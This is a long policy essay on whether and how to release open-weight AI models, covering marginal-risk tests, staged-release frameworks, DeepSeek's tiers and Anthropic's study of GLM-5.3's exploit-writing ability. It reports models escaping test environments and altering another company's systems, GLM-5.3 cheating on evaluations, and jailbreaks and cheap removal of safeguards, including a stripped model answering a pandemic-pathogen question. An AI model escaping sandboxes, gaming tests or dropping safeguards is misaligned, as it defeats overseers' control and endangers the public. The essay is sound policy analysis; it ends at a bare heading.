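NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, applied the marginal-risk test to government policy in its 2024 report. It found the evidence insufficient to conclude either that restrictions on open weights were warranted or that they would never be appropriate. If openness is presumed, inconclusive evidence means no restriction, and the agency recommended none for the time being. It added that a ban would cut off much of the research needed to settle the question.

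NTIA proposed that the government do three things:

- Collect evidence. For each risk, officials would choose leading indicators, such as a new ability in closed models that open ones are likely to gain later. They would also set criteria for which models needed testing before anyone published the weights.
- Evaluate it. Officials would compare each indicator with a threshold set in advance. They would also track the "policymaking runway", the time it takes open models to match a new ability in closed ones.
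- Act on it. If the added risks substantially outweighed the added benefits, the government could restrict access to weights or intervene elsewhere, for example by controlling dangerous materials. A restriction on weights "should require significant evidence of risk".

A restriction works best before any open model has the ability it targets, so it matters how far closed models are ahead. Bengio and colleagues estimated in early 2026 that the leading closed models were less than a year ahead on prominent benchmarks, and judging by Kimi K3, the gap seems to have narrowed since. NTIA also admitted that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor or respond to many of the risks.

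Federal policy then shifted somewhat. In August 2026 the White House showed leading AI companies a plan for the voluntary review of advanced models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the plan left out open models. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) that the plan covered closed American models with state-of-the-art cyberattack abilities, and that the government might add open-weight models later if they made a breakthrough. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that the government had still not published the framework and that its coverage remained unclear.

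The exemption gives developers of open models the presumption they wanted, but it drops NTIA's condition that some models be tested before release. Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, opposes banning open models but sees no reason to excuse them from review. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) gives the example of Meta, which planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 after its closed predecessor had reached the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. He argues that it makes no sense to test the new model less rigorously because more people will be able to change it.

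### How much evidence a restriction would need

Brooks wants restriction to be a last resort. He asks regulators to consider their confidence in an estimate of harm as well as the harm's size and likelihood, and he opposes restricting a general-purpose technology on low-confidence projections. In August 2025 he also argued that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages, a claim that is much harder to defend after the Hugging Face breach.

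He presumes in favour of release but accepts that open models are easier to misuse than equivalent closed ones. If necessary, he would have governments require frontier developers to obtain outside evaluations before release, share the findings with official institutes and record the reasons for their decision.

Dries Buytaert, who founded the web-publishing project Drupal, called more than a decade ago for something like an FDA for software. In *Responsibility follows control* (Buytaert, 2026), he gives up that comparison because the FDA approves a drug for particular uses and a general-purpose model has too many. He now prefers the rules for cars, under which manufacturers certify their vehicles and drivers pass a test. AI developers would likewise answer for testing and release, companies that build products for what their systems can do, and users for deliberate misuse. Unlike a carmaker,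 though, an AI developer cannot recall a faulty model once its weights are public.

Before a government blocks a release, Buytaert wants clear evidence that the answer to both of these questions is yes:

1. Would the release make catastrophic harm much easier, compared with closed models and other tools people can already use?
2. Would blocking it meaningfully reduce that danger, and not just move access to another country or distribution channel?

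By catastrophic he means mass casualties or something comparably severe, which excludes ordinary fraud. As of July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that an open model had crossed that threshold, but he thought one eventually would. Almost any national restriction could fail on the second question once a foreign developer has published a similar model. MacCarthy replies that a ban need not block all access, because governments can enforce it against the hosting sites and cloud companies that most people rely on.

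### The companies behind the July letter

On July 24, 2026, 25 companies published a three-page letter asking Washington to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. It appeared four days after reports that the administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese open models. The signatories concede in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse, but argue that closed models are not safe by default either, because "they can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect".

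Most signatories had something to gain. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026) lists chipmakers, server vendors, cloud operators, software firms and venture funds. Nvidia sells chips to the many businesses that run open models themselves, and software firms such as Box and ServiceNow benefit when models are cheap. Meta and Mistral publish weights. Tom's Hardware reported that no signatory sold access to a closed frontier model, although Meta had begun offering the closed Muse Spark 1.1 two weeks earlier.

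The list soon became harder to explain by self-interest alone. Willison, in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories, including OpenAI, and Google also joined. Anthropic did not, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied wanting a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. Axios pointed out that companies with closed models also stand to gain financially when governments scrutinise open ones, which critics such as the Trump adviser David Sacks call regulatory capture.

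An October 2026 proposal would use some of those interests as leverage. The leading laboratories have asked Congress for protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats, including the theft of their models. In the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer propose granting this "safe harbor" only to laboratories that commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule. For those laboratories, openness would be an obligation rather than just a presumption. But each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation, so in practice the developer would need evidence of safety before publishing.

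### Whether small risks add up

The main objection to the marginal-risk argument is that each release changes the baseline for the next. If a government allows any release that raises the total risk of some misuse by no more than 5%, ten successive releases could each comply with the rule and together raise that risk by about 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63).

The 2026 forum post *marginal risk is bs* points out that a developer could also get around the limit by taking smaller steps. A model that adds 10% would fail, but two successive models that each add just under 5% would pass, even though together they add nearly as much.

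In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) call this gradual build-up a "boiling frog" dynamic. They found that at least six AI companies' safety policies referred to risk relative to competitors' models, and warned that the least careful company could set the standard for all. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* traces the problem to the choice of baseline. If developers compare each new model with the riskiest ones already available, every model can look acceptable while the total risk becomes intolerable.

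Defenders of openness can reply that releases are often substitutes for one another. A criminal who already has one model gains little from a second that does the same things, so ten similar releases don't produce ten separate increases in risk. Williams and colleagues accept this logic but doubt some of the conditions it depends on: criminals have to know about the first model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two together. The reply also fails if each model is a little more capable than the last, the case that worries critics most.

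A better reply, from the fifth step of the marginal-risk analysis, is that defences improve too. If each release raises the risk by 5% and better defences then cut it by 4%, the risk is only about 8% higher after ten rounds. With a cut of about 4.8% per round, it would not rise. Such improvement is plausible for software flaws, which defenders can use the same models to find and repair. It is much less plausible for fake intimate images, where Kapoor and colleagues doubted that technical defences would work.

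The most convincing answer is to keep the marginal test for individual releases and add a fixed ceiling on total risk. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, already distinguishes between static historical standards and marginal risk assessments. If the ceiling were 20% above the starting level, three releases that each raised risk by 5% would bring the total to about 16% above that level. A fourth would be refused because it would bring the total to about 22%. NTIA's thresholds could serve as the ceiling if officials did not raise them with every new model.

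A ceiling is compatible with presuming openness, since whoever wants to stop a release would still have to show that it crosses the limit. But the fourth developer would lose the right to publish mainly because of what the first three did, and refusing it would do nothing about the models already in circulation. Officials would also need a reasonable estimate of total risk, which is harder to measure than the difference between two models. Without a ceiling of some kind, Buytaert's first question has the same weakness as the 5% rule, because a long series of releases could make catastrophe much easier even if no single release made it much easier than the one before.

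## The view that access should widen step by step as evidence comes in

Some developers and researchers think that nobody can sensibly judge whether an advanced model's weights are fit to publish until people have used the model. They want the developer to first offer the model to a small group through a hosted service, study the results, and widen access only if the results justify it.

At each stage, the developer can learn things that its own tests miss, such as what customers try to do with the model. Widening access in steps also gives defenders time, before attackers can download the model, to repair the weaknesses it can find. A developer that hosts a model can still publish the weights later, but waiting delays everyone who would have used them.

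The developer must be willing to stop partway. If every model is eventually released for open download regardless of the results, the stages delay publication without testing anything.

### Thinking Machines' stages

In its July 2026 proposal, Thinking Machines asks whether the model is safe and whether the world around it is ready. A model that fails on readiness may pass a year later with the same weights, because companies have since patched their software. At each step, Thinking Machines wants to "choose the most open option the evidence supports".

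It describes four kinds of access, each with its own purpose:

- **Early hosted access for defenders.** Trusted organisations use the model to find and patch flaws in their own systems. Thinking Machines compares this to responsible disclosure, in which someone who discovers a software flaw tells the vendor privately so that it can ship a fix before the public hears about it.
- **Fine-tuning for vetted defenders.** They train the model to detect or block attacks. The team that won the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US military research agency DARPA, fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws.
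- **White-box access for vetted safety researchers.** They can examine and alter the model's internal workings, much as engineers crash-test a car. Researchers learned how easily refusals can be removed only because they had open weights to study.
- **Monitored access for the public.** The developer looks for patterns of misuse that might continue or grow after it gives up control.

White-box access could take place on the provider's machines or through a download, which the provider could not revoke.

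Thinking Machines acknowledges that defenders need to work with capable models to prepare for them, but that each step in this plan also gives access to more people who might misuse the model. Its main compromise is hosted fine-tuning, which lets customers retrain a model while the provider keeps control. These customers can do more harm than those who can only send requests. The company, which sells hosted fine-tuning through Tinker, says this approach captures most of the benefits of openness. That claim is too generous for users who want to keep sensitive data in-house, as Hugging Face did after the July break-in.

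Thinking Machines itself points out the larger gap. It calls the proposal "a high-level framework, not a complete release standard" and leaves four questions open: what evidence should justify each move, how uncertainty should affect the decision, what changes in capability or accessibility should halt progress, and how to measure the world's readiness. It has promised a more detailed framework with access criteria and stop conditions. Until those exist, two developers could follow the rule faithfully and reach opposite decisions from the same test results.

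Thinking Machines justified publishing Inkling's weights with safety tests and comparisons with existing open models, and it noted that Inkling was not at the frontier. The staged path did not determine that release and is mainly a plan for stronger models.

### Four dimensions and three zones

Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and the model developer Z.ai went further in November 2026. Their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* is meant for the few open models whose abilities in dangerous fields approach the best available. It takes its "red lines" (unacceptable outcomes) and "yellow lines" (early warnings of those outcomes) from an earlier framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. That framework relied on checking customers' identities and filtering their requests, which a developer can't do once it has published the weights.

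The new framework asks developers to judge a release on four dimensions:

- **Deployment environment (E)** covers where people run the model and under what oversight. A published model can end up in a hospital, a bank or an unregulated personal project.
- **Threat source (T)** covers who or what could cause harm. The users range from ordinary people with published jailbreaks (prompts that get round refusals) to organisations with resources like a developer's own. They also help one another. A professional team can strip out a model's safeguards and share the result with people who could never have done the work themselves.
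- **Enabling capability (C)** covers what the model can do. For an open model, this means whatever a well-resourced actor could get out of it by fine-tuning, which may be much more than the published version will do.
- **Societal resilience (R)** covers how well society can withstand the harm and recover. Examples include secure software, checks on orders for synthetic DNA and a public that can recognise manipulation.

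The first three determine how much risk a release creates, and resilience determines how much society can absorb. In shorthand, a release crosses the threshold when:

exposure(*E*, *T*, *C*) > *R*

The framework calls for a "holistic judgment" rather than a calculation, and it gives no units for either side of the inequality. But the inequality explains why a developer might reasonably hold a model back and publish it later. For example, suppose a model can exploit a flaw in software used by most hospitals. In March, few hospitals have installed the patch, so publishing the weights would cross the threshold. By September, nearly all of them have installed it, and publishing the same weights may no longer cross the threshold.

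It also explains why the capability limit must be lower for an open release than for a hosted one. Publication increases *E* and *T*, so a smaller *C* is enough to cross the threshold.

Once the developer has made that judgment, it places the release in one of three zones:

| Zone | Assessment of the risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even for versions that others have modified maliciously | Publish the weights, with documentation and a channel for reports of harm |
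| Yellow | Tolerable only if the developer and hosting platforms take precautions | Restrict or stage access, for example through a hosted service or downloads for approved users |
| Red | The model crosses a red line | Suspend or postpone release and evaluate again |

The framework differs most from one for hosted models in the yellow zone, because publishing the weights removes the monitoring and blocking that would often make a yellow-zone risk tolerable. A developer should therefore not allow unrestricted download of a yellow-zone model until the developer has reduced the risk or society can absorb more of it. If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, the developer can only help other people defend themselves.

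Concordia AI and Z.ai also want developers to repeat the relevant tests after any material change, including a change in release mode. Good test results from a hosted service would therefore not be enough to justify releasing the weights.

The four dimensions may be less useful for comparing one open model with another. Publication exposes every model to much the same range of users and settings, so *E* and *T* will often be similar. Very large models are an exception because only well-funded groups can run and retrain them. For most other models, the decision will depend on capability, which developers can test, and resilience, which Thinking Machines says it doesn't yet know how to measure.

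### Tiers that may end before open download

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) of the Centre for Future Generations, a research organisation in Brussels, proposed a similar arrangement more than a year earlier in *Beyond the Binary*. They want a developer to open a model in proportion to how safe it has shown the model to be.

Most AI systems could remain open to everyone. If a frontier model exceeds a safety threshold but would clearly benefit science, the developer would let only credentialed researchers download it. The precedents are biomedical databases such as UK Biobank, which give approved scientists access to sensitive data if they meet security standards. Other people could experiment with the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment that does not give them its weights.

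They also ask whether some future models will be too capable for any safe tier of openness, which would leave most of the world without access. They answer that this may follow naturally from taking the risks seriously. Thinking Machines and Z.ai also allow for keeping a model closed, but they present that as a decision to revisit.

The schemes differ more over who sets the limits. Özcan and colleagues would have government AI safety institutes develop the thresholds and tests, with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. They suggest borrowing the UK institute's "safety case", a structured argument in which a developer makes a precise claim about safety, supplies evidence and explains how the evidence supports the claim. Under Thinking Machines' plan, developers judge the evidence themselves.

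They want common limits because they think one company's caution achieves little if another publishes an equivalent model. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed Claude Opus 4 might pose a high risk of helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's open R1, updated that May, scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. The comparison is suggestive at best, as the paper partly concedes, because those benchmarks didn't measure the abilities that worried Anthropic.

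Restricted downloads also cost money, since someone has to verify researchers, maintain the infrastructure and monitor its use. A single leak would also undo the restriction.

### DeepSeek's three tiers

DeepSeek made this idea company policy on December 3, 2026, when it published a 12-page summary of how it decides whether to release a model. This was a considerable change, because the company had said little about safety testing. The newsletter Transformer had complained in *The problem with DeepSeek* that the documentation for an earlier open model, V3.2, mentioned no safety evaluations before release, so outsiders could not tell whether DeepSeek had done any.

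Under the policy, a model needs separate approvals for DeepSeek's hosted services and for open download. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), published on the Chinese technology site Zhidongxi, gives the fullest account. It lists three questions that DeepSeek's evaluators must answer in order: what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the protections available in the release channel can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The last answer may differ between hosted services and open download.

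The evaluators consider four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model. Concordia AI and Z.ai left loss of control out of their own framework because they found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse.

In each of these areas, DeepSeek compares its candidate with the strongest model anyone can download and with the leading closed models. The result puts the candidate in one of three tiers:

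| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | The usual safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open model, but below the leading closed models | Analysis against the red lines; precautions, preferably ones that still work after release; tests without service-level safeguards; consideration of a staged release; approval by the ethics committee |
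| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | Analysis showing a safety margin between the remaining risk and the red line, recorded internally; committee approval |

DeepSeek must run the tests without service-level safeguards even on L1 candidates if it wants to publish their weights. TechNode notes that the company assigns a separate tier for each risk rather than an overall ranking. A model could therefore be mediocre at most things and L1 for biology, but L3 for cyberattacks. The cyberattack result alone would then keep its weights private unless DeepSeek could document a margin.

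If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026), a report on the broadcaster Phoenix's news site, 凤凰网. Removing the ability would let the company release a model without waiting for society to adapt. Alibaba and Tencent recently announced that they will reduce the cyberattack abilities of their advanced models for this reason. This would probably also make the models less useful to defenders, because finding a flaw to fix it takes many of the same skills as finding one to exploit.

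DeepSeek's ethics committee must have at least seven members, including a chair and two vice chairs. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that the members come from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and that the committee may invite outside experts when necessary. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains that DeepSeek also requires a model's evaluators to be organisationally independent of the people who manage its release.

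On December 4, the news site Guancha reported that the policy document was no longer on DeepSeek's website. The report, 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), includes screenshots of the site's transparency page from both days and relies on copies that social media users had saved. It gives no reason for the removal. ChinaTechNews described the policy a day later without mentioning the removal. DeepSeek may have withdrawn the policy, started revising it or moved the file, so it is too early to treat the tiers as either abandoned or firmly in force.

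### The release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai had already staged the release of GLM-5.3, which belongs to the same series as the model Hugging Face's staff used to investigate their break-in. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, and at first offered it only to selected partners and through paid access. It published the weights on August 28.

Z.ai cited dual-use risks, the danger that abilities useful to defenders would also help attackers. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, vetted security partners evaluated the model in controlled settings before Z.ai widened access and offered an API. Z.ai published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations and release preparations.

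The order of events matches the theory well, since defenders saw the model before the public did and the irreversible step came last. The release also shows that a company can stage access to an open model without making users wait months.

The framework, which Z.ai co-wrote, presents the release as an example to follow but says much less about the evidence. Its description doesn't include the results of the partners' evaluations, any threshold the model had to meet, or any finding that would have kept the weights private. Evaluations can be "complete" without being reassuring. From this account, an outsider can't tell whether the company examined the results and decided to proceed or had planned all along to publish after two weeks.

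The FDA's published documents on norgestrel, by contrast, show which weaknesses in the evidence Karen Murry accepted and why. Z.ai could have published something similar, leaving out any details that would help an attacker.

### Reference models move

DeepSeek's tiers depend partly on what other companies have released, so a model's tier can change even when the danger it poses does not. Suppose the best open model scores 50 on a test of cyberattack skills and the best closed model scores 70. A candidate that scores 60 is in L2 and needs the committee's approval. If DeepSeek publishes it, the best open score rises to 60. A later candidate that scores 58 is then in L1 and needs only the usual assessment, although it would have been in L2 before that release.

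The upper boundary moves too. A candidate that scores 75 starts in L3. If a competitor then launches a closed model that scores 85, the candidate drops to L2. DeepSeek then no longer has to document a safety margin before publishing the candidate, even though it can do just as much damage as before.

This is the gradual build-up that critics of marginal risk describe. DeepSeek has some protection against it. 程 reports that DeepSeek's risk estimates must record both a model's marginal and cumulative contributions to risk. Concordia AI and Z.ai likewise ask developers to review periodically whether a series of releases has changed the appropriate threshold. The red lines don't depend on competitors' models.

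But the policy requires a red-line analysis only for L2 and L3. DeepSeek could fix much of this problem by also requiring one for L1 whenever the strongest open model is near a red line. The reply that similar releases substitute for one another has some force, but less if the new model is cheaper to run or easier to modify. Thinking Machines considered this kind of accessibility when it assessed Inkling, while DeepSeek bases its tiers on ability.

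### Safety margins and self-assessment

An L3 model needs a safety margin, but nobody outside DeepSeek knows how large. ChinaTechNews reports that the company relies on expert judgment instead of fixed numerical limits, and that it has not committed to publishing its full margin analyses. 程 lists quantifying the margin among the problems the whole industry still has to solve.

There is a reasonable case for avoiding numerical limits. A trial can measure a contraceptive's failure rate, but an estimate of how much a model raises the chance of a biological attack could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. A precise limit might only make a guess look more reliable than it is. Numerical targets didn't settle the norgestrel decision either.

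Those targets were still useful because the company and the regulator had set them before the results came in. A developer can also set conditions in advance in words. For example, it could announce that it will not publish a model if a retrained version completes a particular kind of attack without human help, or if the security partners report a serious flaw that vendors haven't fixed. If it then published the model anyway, it would have to explain why.

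DeepSeek has promised part of this. It says it will use each new model card to confirm that it carried out the evaluation, summarise the results, including any from outside evaluators, and give its reasons for the release. Outsiders would then have something to question, although they would see the reasoning only after the weights were released.

The same company would still run the tests, interpret them and profit from the release. In *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, an article for the Chinese financial outlet Yicai, 刘 (2026) doubts whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests. Separating evaluators from release managers should help, but the committee above them includes people from the management and product teams, and the policy allows outside experts without requiring them.

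External evaluation is a partial answer. DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI to assess its V4-Pro model, and the results appeared in November. Concordia AI also helped write the red lines that DeepSeek uses and the framework that presents GLM-5.3 as a good example. This suggests that a handful of organisations are writing the rules, applying them and advising the companies they cover. That is a good reason to want the public institutes that Özcan and colleagues propose, though it doesn't suggest that Concordia AI's findings are unreliable.

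### How long a stage should last

Z.ai went from announcement to open weights in two weeks. OpenAI took nine months with GPT-2, and the women in HRA Pharma's main trial were supposed to keep diaries for 24 weeks. Two weeks is very little time to learn how people will misuse a model. It is also a short time to prepare defences, because partners have to find flaws, vendors have to write patches, and thousands of organisations have to install them.

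Thinking Machines argues that the stages of a release must be short enough for what defenders learn to remain relevant. If a competitor publishes a similar model during a long stage, the developer has made its users wait and delayed attackers very little.

Even a brief stage can be worthwhile if it has a specific purpose, and this is the better reply to critics of short stages. Two weeks might be enough for a few software vendors to fix the most serious flaws a model has found in their products, but it would not be enough to prepare hospitals in general for cheaper and more frequent attacks. If evidence determined the length of the stage, the developer would end it when the vendors had shipped the fixes, whether that took ten days or three months. Z.ai's stated condition, that evaluations and preparations be complete, covers the company's own work but not the defenders' work.

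## The view that dangerous capability must be shown safe before open release

Some researchers and policy specialists think staged release is not enough for a model that might help someone cause mass harm. They would require its developer to keep the weights private until it had shown that open release is acceptably safe. If a test were inconclusive, the developer could not release the weights, whereas under NTIA's approach it still could.

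Much of the case for this view rests on the fact that only the developer has the weights before release, so outsiders can do little testing without its help. If a developer may publish when evidence is missing, it has a reason not to test carefully, because the results might give it a reason to stop. Requiring proof of safety gives it a reason to test. It also avoids waiting for proof of danger, which might be an outbreak in the case of an engineered disease.

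Under a 1938 US law, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. In September 1960 the FDA received an application for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the reviewer, had no proof that it was dangerous. She repeatedly found the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time, until reports from Germany in late 1961 linked the drug to severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress replaced the 60-day rule with a requirement that the FDA approve a new drug before a company can sell it.

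The demand for proof would cover few models. Most couldn't help anyone cause mass harm, and their developers would have nothing to prove.

### Approval before marketing

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell asked whether a process like drug approval would work for the most advanced AI models. They define approval regulation as a minimum set of experiments combined with a government licence that depends at least partly on the results. A drug company needs permission to begin testing on people, usually runs three phases of trials, and then applies to sell the drug for a named use. It can't get approval to sell the drug without the trials.

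Carpenter and Ezell found several ways in which the drug approval model fits AI poorly. One is that the product is harder to define. The drug sold is the same as the drug tested, whereas a fine-tuned model may behave quite differently from the one a regulator examined. Another is Knightian uncertainty, where nobody can put sensible probabilities on the harms or even list them all. Risks from AI may also spread from one place to another, and many parties share the work of building and using a model. For an open model, these include the developer, the people who retrain it, the sites that host it and the final users.

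Open release makes the first problem worse, but it also gives a regulator a definite point at which it could require a licence, because a developer publishes a model's weights once, on a known date. A company can change a hosted model every week, so it is hard to say when approval should happen.

Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval, but they warn against applying it simplistically and suggest that governments first learn from other kinds of AI regulation and from better testing methods. That advice is sensible if regulators have time to wait. Supporters of strict proof of safety would answer that developers are publishing stronger models in the meantime.

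### What a safety case would have to contain

Özcan and colleagues suggest using safety cases for AI. These are structured arguments that British regulators have long required from operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. The operator writes the argument and the regulator looks for flaws in it. Safety cases suit AI better than a fixed list of trials because a developer can choose whatever evidence fits its model.

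*Safety Cases* (2024), by Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, describes several kinds of argument for an AI model's safety. A developer could argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, or that it would behave well despite being able to do harm. Publishing the weights removes the outside controls, and users can train away the good behaviour. A developer who wants to release the weights must therefore rely mostly on showing that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, perhaps supported by evidence that society could absorb the harm.

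Suppose a developer claims that nobody with a budget under $100,000 could modify its model to write working attacks on an up-to-date browser. The developer would need to show that its own engineers had tried with at least that much money and failed, that outside testers had also failed, and that no common tool changes the result.

Even a test record with no successful attacks would be weaker evidence of safety than it looks. If testers make 300 independent attempts and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be about 1% (a common rule of thumb divides three by the number of attempts). At that rate, an attacker who can try 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). A developer therefore has to state both how many attempts an attacker could make and how often a single attempt succeeds.

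### MacCarthy's case for equal review

MacCarthy wants open and closed models to pass the same review before they reach the American market, mainly because both can misbehave in the same ways. Security researchers reported that Moonshot's open Kimi K3 escaped its test environment, much as closed models from American companies had, though it did not break into anyone else's site.

MacCarthy also rejects the complaint that safety controls in an open model are pointless because users can remove them, sometimes in minutes. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese open model with its guardrails removed how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic, and it answered, though the answer may not have worked. MacCarthy replies that people can also defeat the safeguards on closed models, by fine-tuning them or by training another model on their output, and that a protection is still worth installing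 even if someone might remove it.

This reply is only partly convincing. A provider that offers fine-tuning can inspect a customer's training data and close the account, but nobody can do either for a downloaded model. The better answer is to have reviewers judge an open model as if its safeguards were gone. They would then apply the same standard to open and closed models, but judge the open model under harsher conditions.

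MacCarthy also thinks a review without consequences would be ineffective, so he would ban models that fail. The ban would be based on a model's capabilities, and developers could freely publish open models that passed.

### Anthropic's study of GLM-5.3

The best-known evidence for a stricter rule comes from a company that sells closed models. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) appeared on September 29, 2026, a month after Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3. It compares that model with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which selected defenders had used to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software.

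The researchers wanted to know whether GLM-5.3 could build a complete exploit, meaning code that turns a software flaw into a working attack. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, sets out the results of two benchmarks, both run in isolated environments:

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Complete exploit for a known flaw in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome | 50 of 410 attempts (12%) | 56 of 410 attempts (14%) |
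| Full hijack of a program's execution, across 100 tasks in open-source projects | 4% | 6% |

The gap between the two models is small enough to be chance. On the second test, GLM-5.3's predecessor GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.6 both scored zero. Anthropic took this as a sign that GLM-5.3 had crossed a threshold, but that benchmark alone is weak evidence. If each model tried each task once and two equally able models had four successes between them, the newer one would get all four about one time in 16.

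In a less formal trial, one researcher had GLM-5.3 work for a day on a local copy of a popular browser and spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several previously unknown flaws and built a web page that combined them to read files on a visitor's computer.

Fasano and colleagues also tested the models' safeguards in simulated attacks. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never worked on the safeguarded Claude models. Vonk puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at about $1,200. Anthropic concluded that the lax safeguards "significantly increase the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors", but added that defenders could benefit from the same capabilities.

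The comparison of safeguards fairly describes what an attacker faces, but it is less fair as a criticism of Z.ai in particular, since any open model would do badly against a hosted one that its provider can filter. Z.ai had described its precautions in August, before Anthropic's study. Baptista and Chen reported that these precautions included screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to reject malicious tasks. Someone running a downloaded copy can leave out the screening and monitoring.

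Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion, since restrictions on open models would favour its closed ones. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) describes a dispute between Dario Amodei, who favours caution, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who wants more American open models.

However, independent tests mostly support the finding about ability. In its own assessment, published on September 17, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had ranked GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks. Japan's AI Safety Institute rated the model's ability to develop attack code at more than twice its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

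The research group Epoch AI produced the most concrete result. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, describe how GLM-5.3 used security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users of its Firefox browser to identify the flaws and build attacks on six recent releases. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, puts the cost at roughly $1,000 per attack, so a safety case that made the $100,000 claim above would have failed.

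One reason for caution about the scores is that cheating can inflate a benchmark result. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the testing company Irregular saw the model succeed at some multistage attacks but break its instructions in separate evaluations. It is harder to see how cheating could explain a web page that actually reads a visitor's files.

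None of these tests measured harm. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued a few weeks after the release that there was little public evidence that much had changed, and that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos Preview had leaked in April. A run of critical software flaws followed in October. In Lambert (2026), *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, he largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous about it and doubted that "fine" was the right word. He pointed out that an attacker with a Firefox exploit still has to get people to visit the malicious page.

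His argument is good against predictions of immediate disaster. It is weaker against the case for proof before release, which doesn't depend on disaster being likely. But it does show that supporters of proof before release have to say whether "mass harm" includes many more ordinary break-ins or only something like a failed power grid. GLM-5.3 might be acceptable to release only under the second definition.

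The timing of the official tests is a clearer argument for requiring approval. CAISI published its findings on GLM-5.3 20 days after the weights came out. The dates in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) show a gap of 22 days for the previous model. An approval rule would require the same tests before the weights are released, perhaps delaying release by a few weeks.

### Foreign developers

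Z.ai is a Chinese company, so an American approval agency could not have stopped it from publishing GLM-5.3. Uren (2026) made a similar point in June in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, where he interpreted a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, as an admission that no one could restrict offensive AI to well-intentioned people any longer.

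MacCarthy would make compliance with American safety rules a condition of selling in the United States, for both foreign and domestic models. That could matter to Chinese companies, which *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes as giving the weights away and selling services around them, but not to a developer with no American business to lose. To address the risks that remain, MacCarthy looks to cooperation with China on narrow dangers such as biological weapons, and notes that the two governments already work together against online scam centres.

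A national rule can also be useful even if it only gives defenders time to prepare. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, estimated that GLM-5.2 was 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released in the first nine months of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives the gap for GLM-5.3. If American companies kept their strongest models closed and foreign ones did not, defenders would have around half a year. That benefit is modest, but the 10,000 vulnerabilities found with Mythos Preview suggest it is real.

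### Copies that are already public

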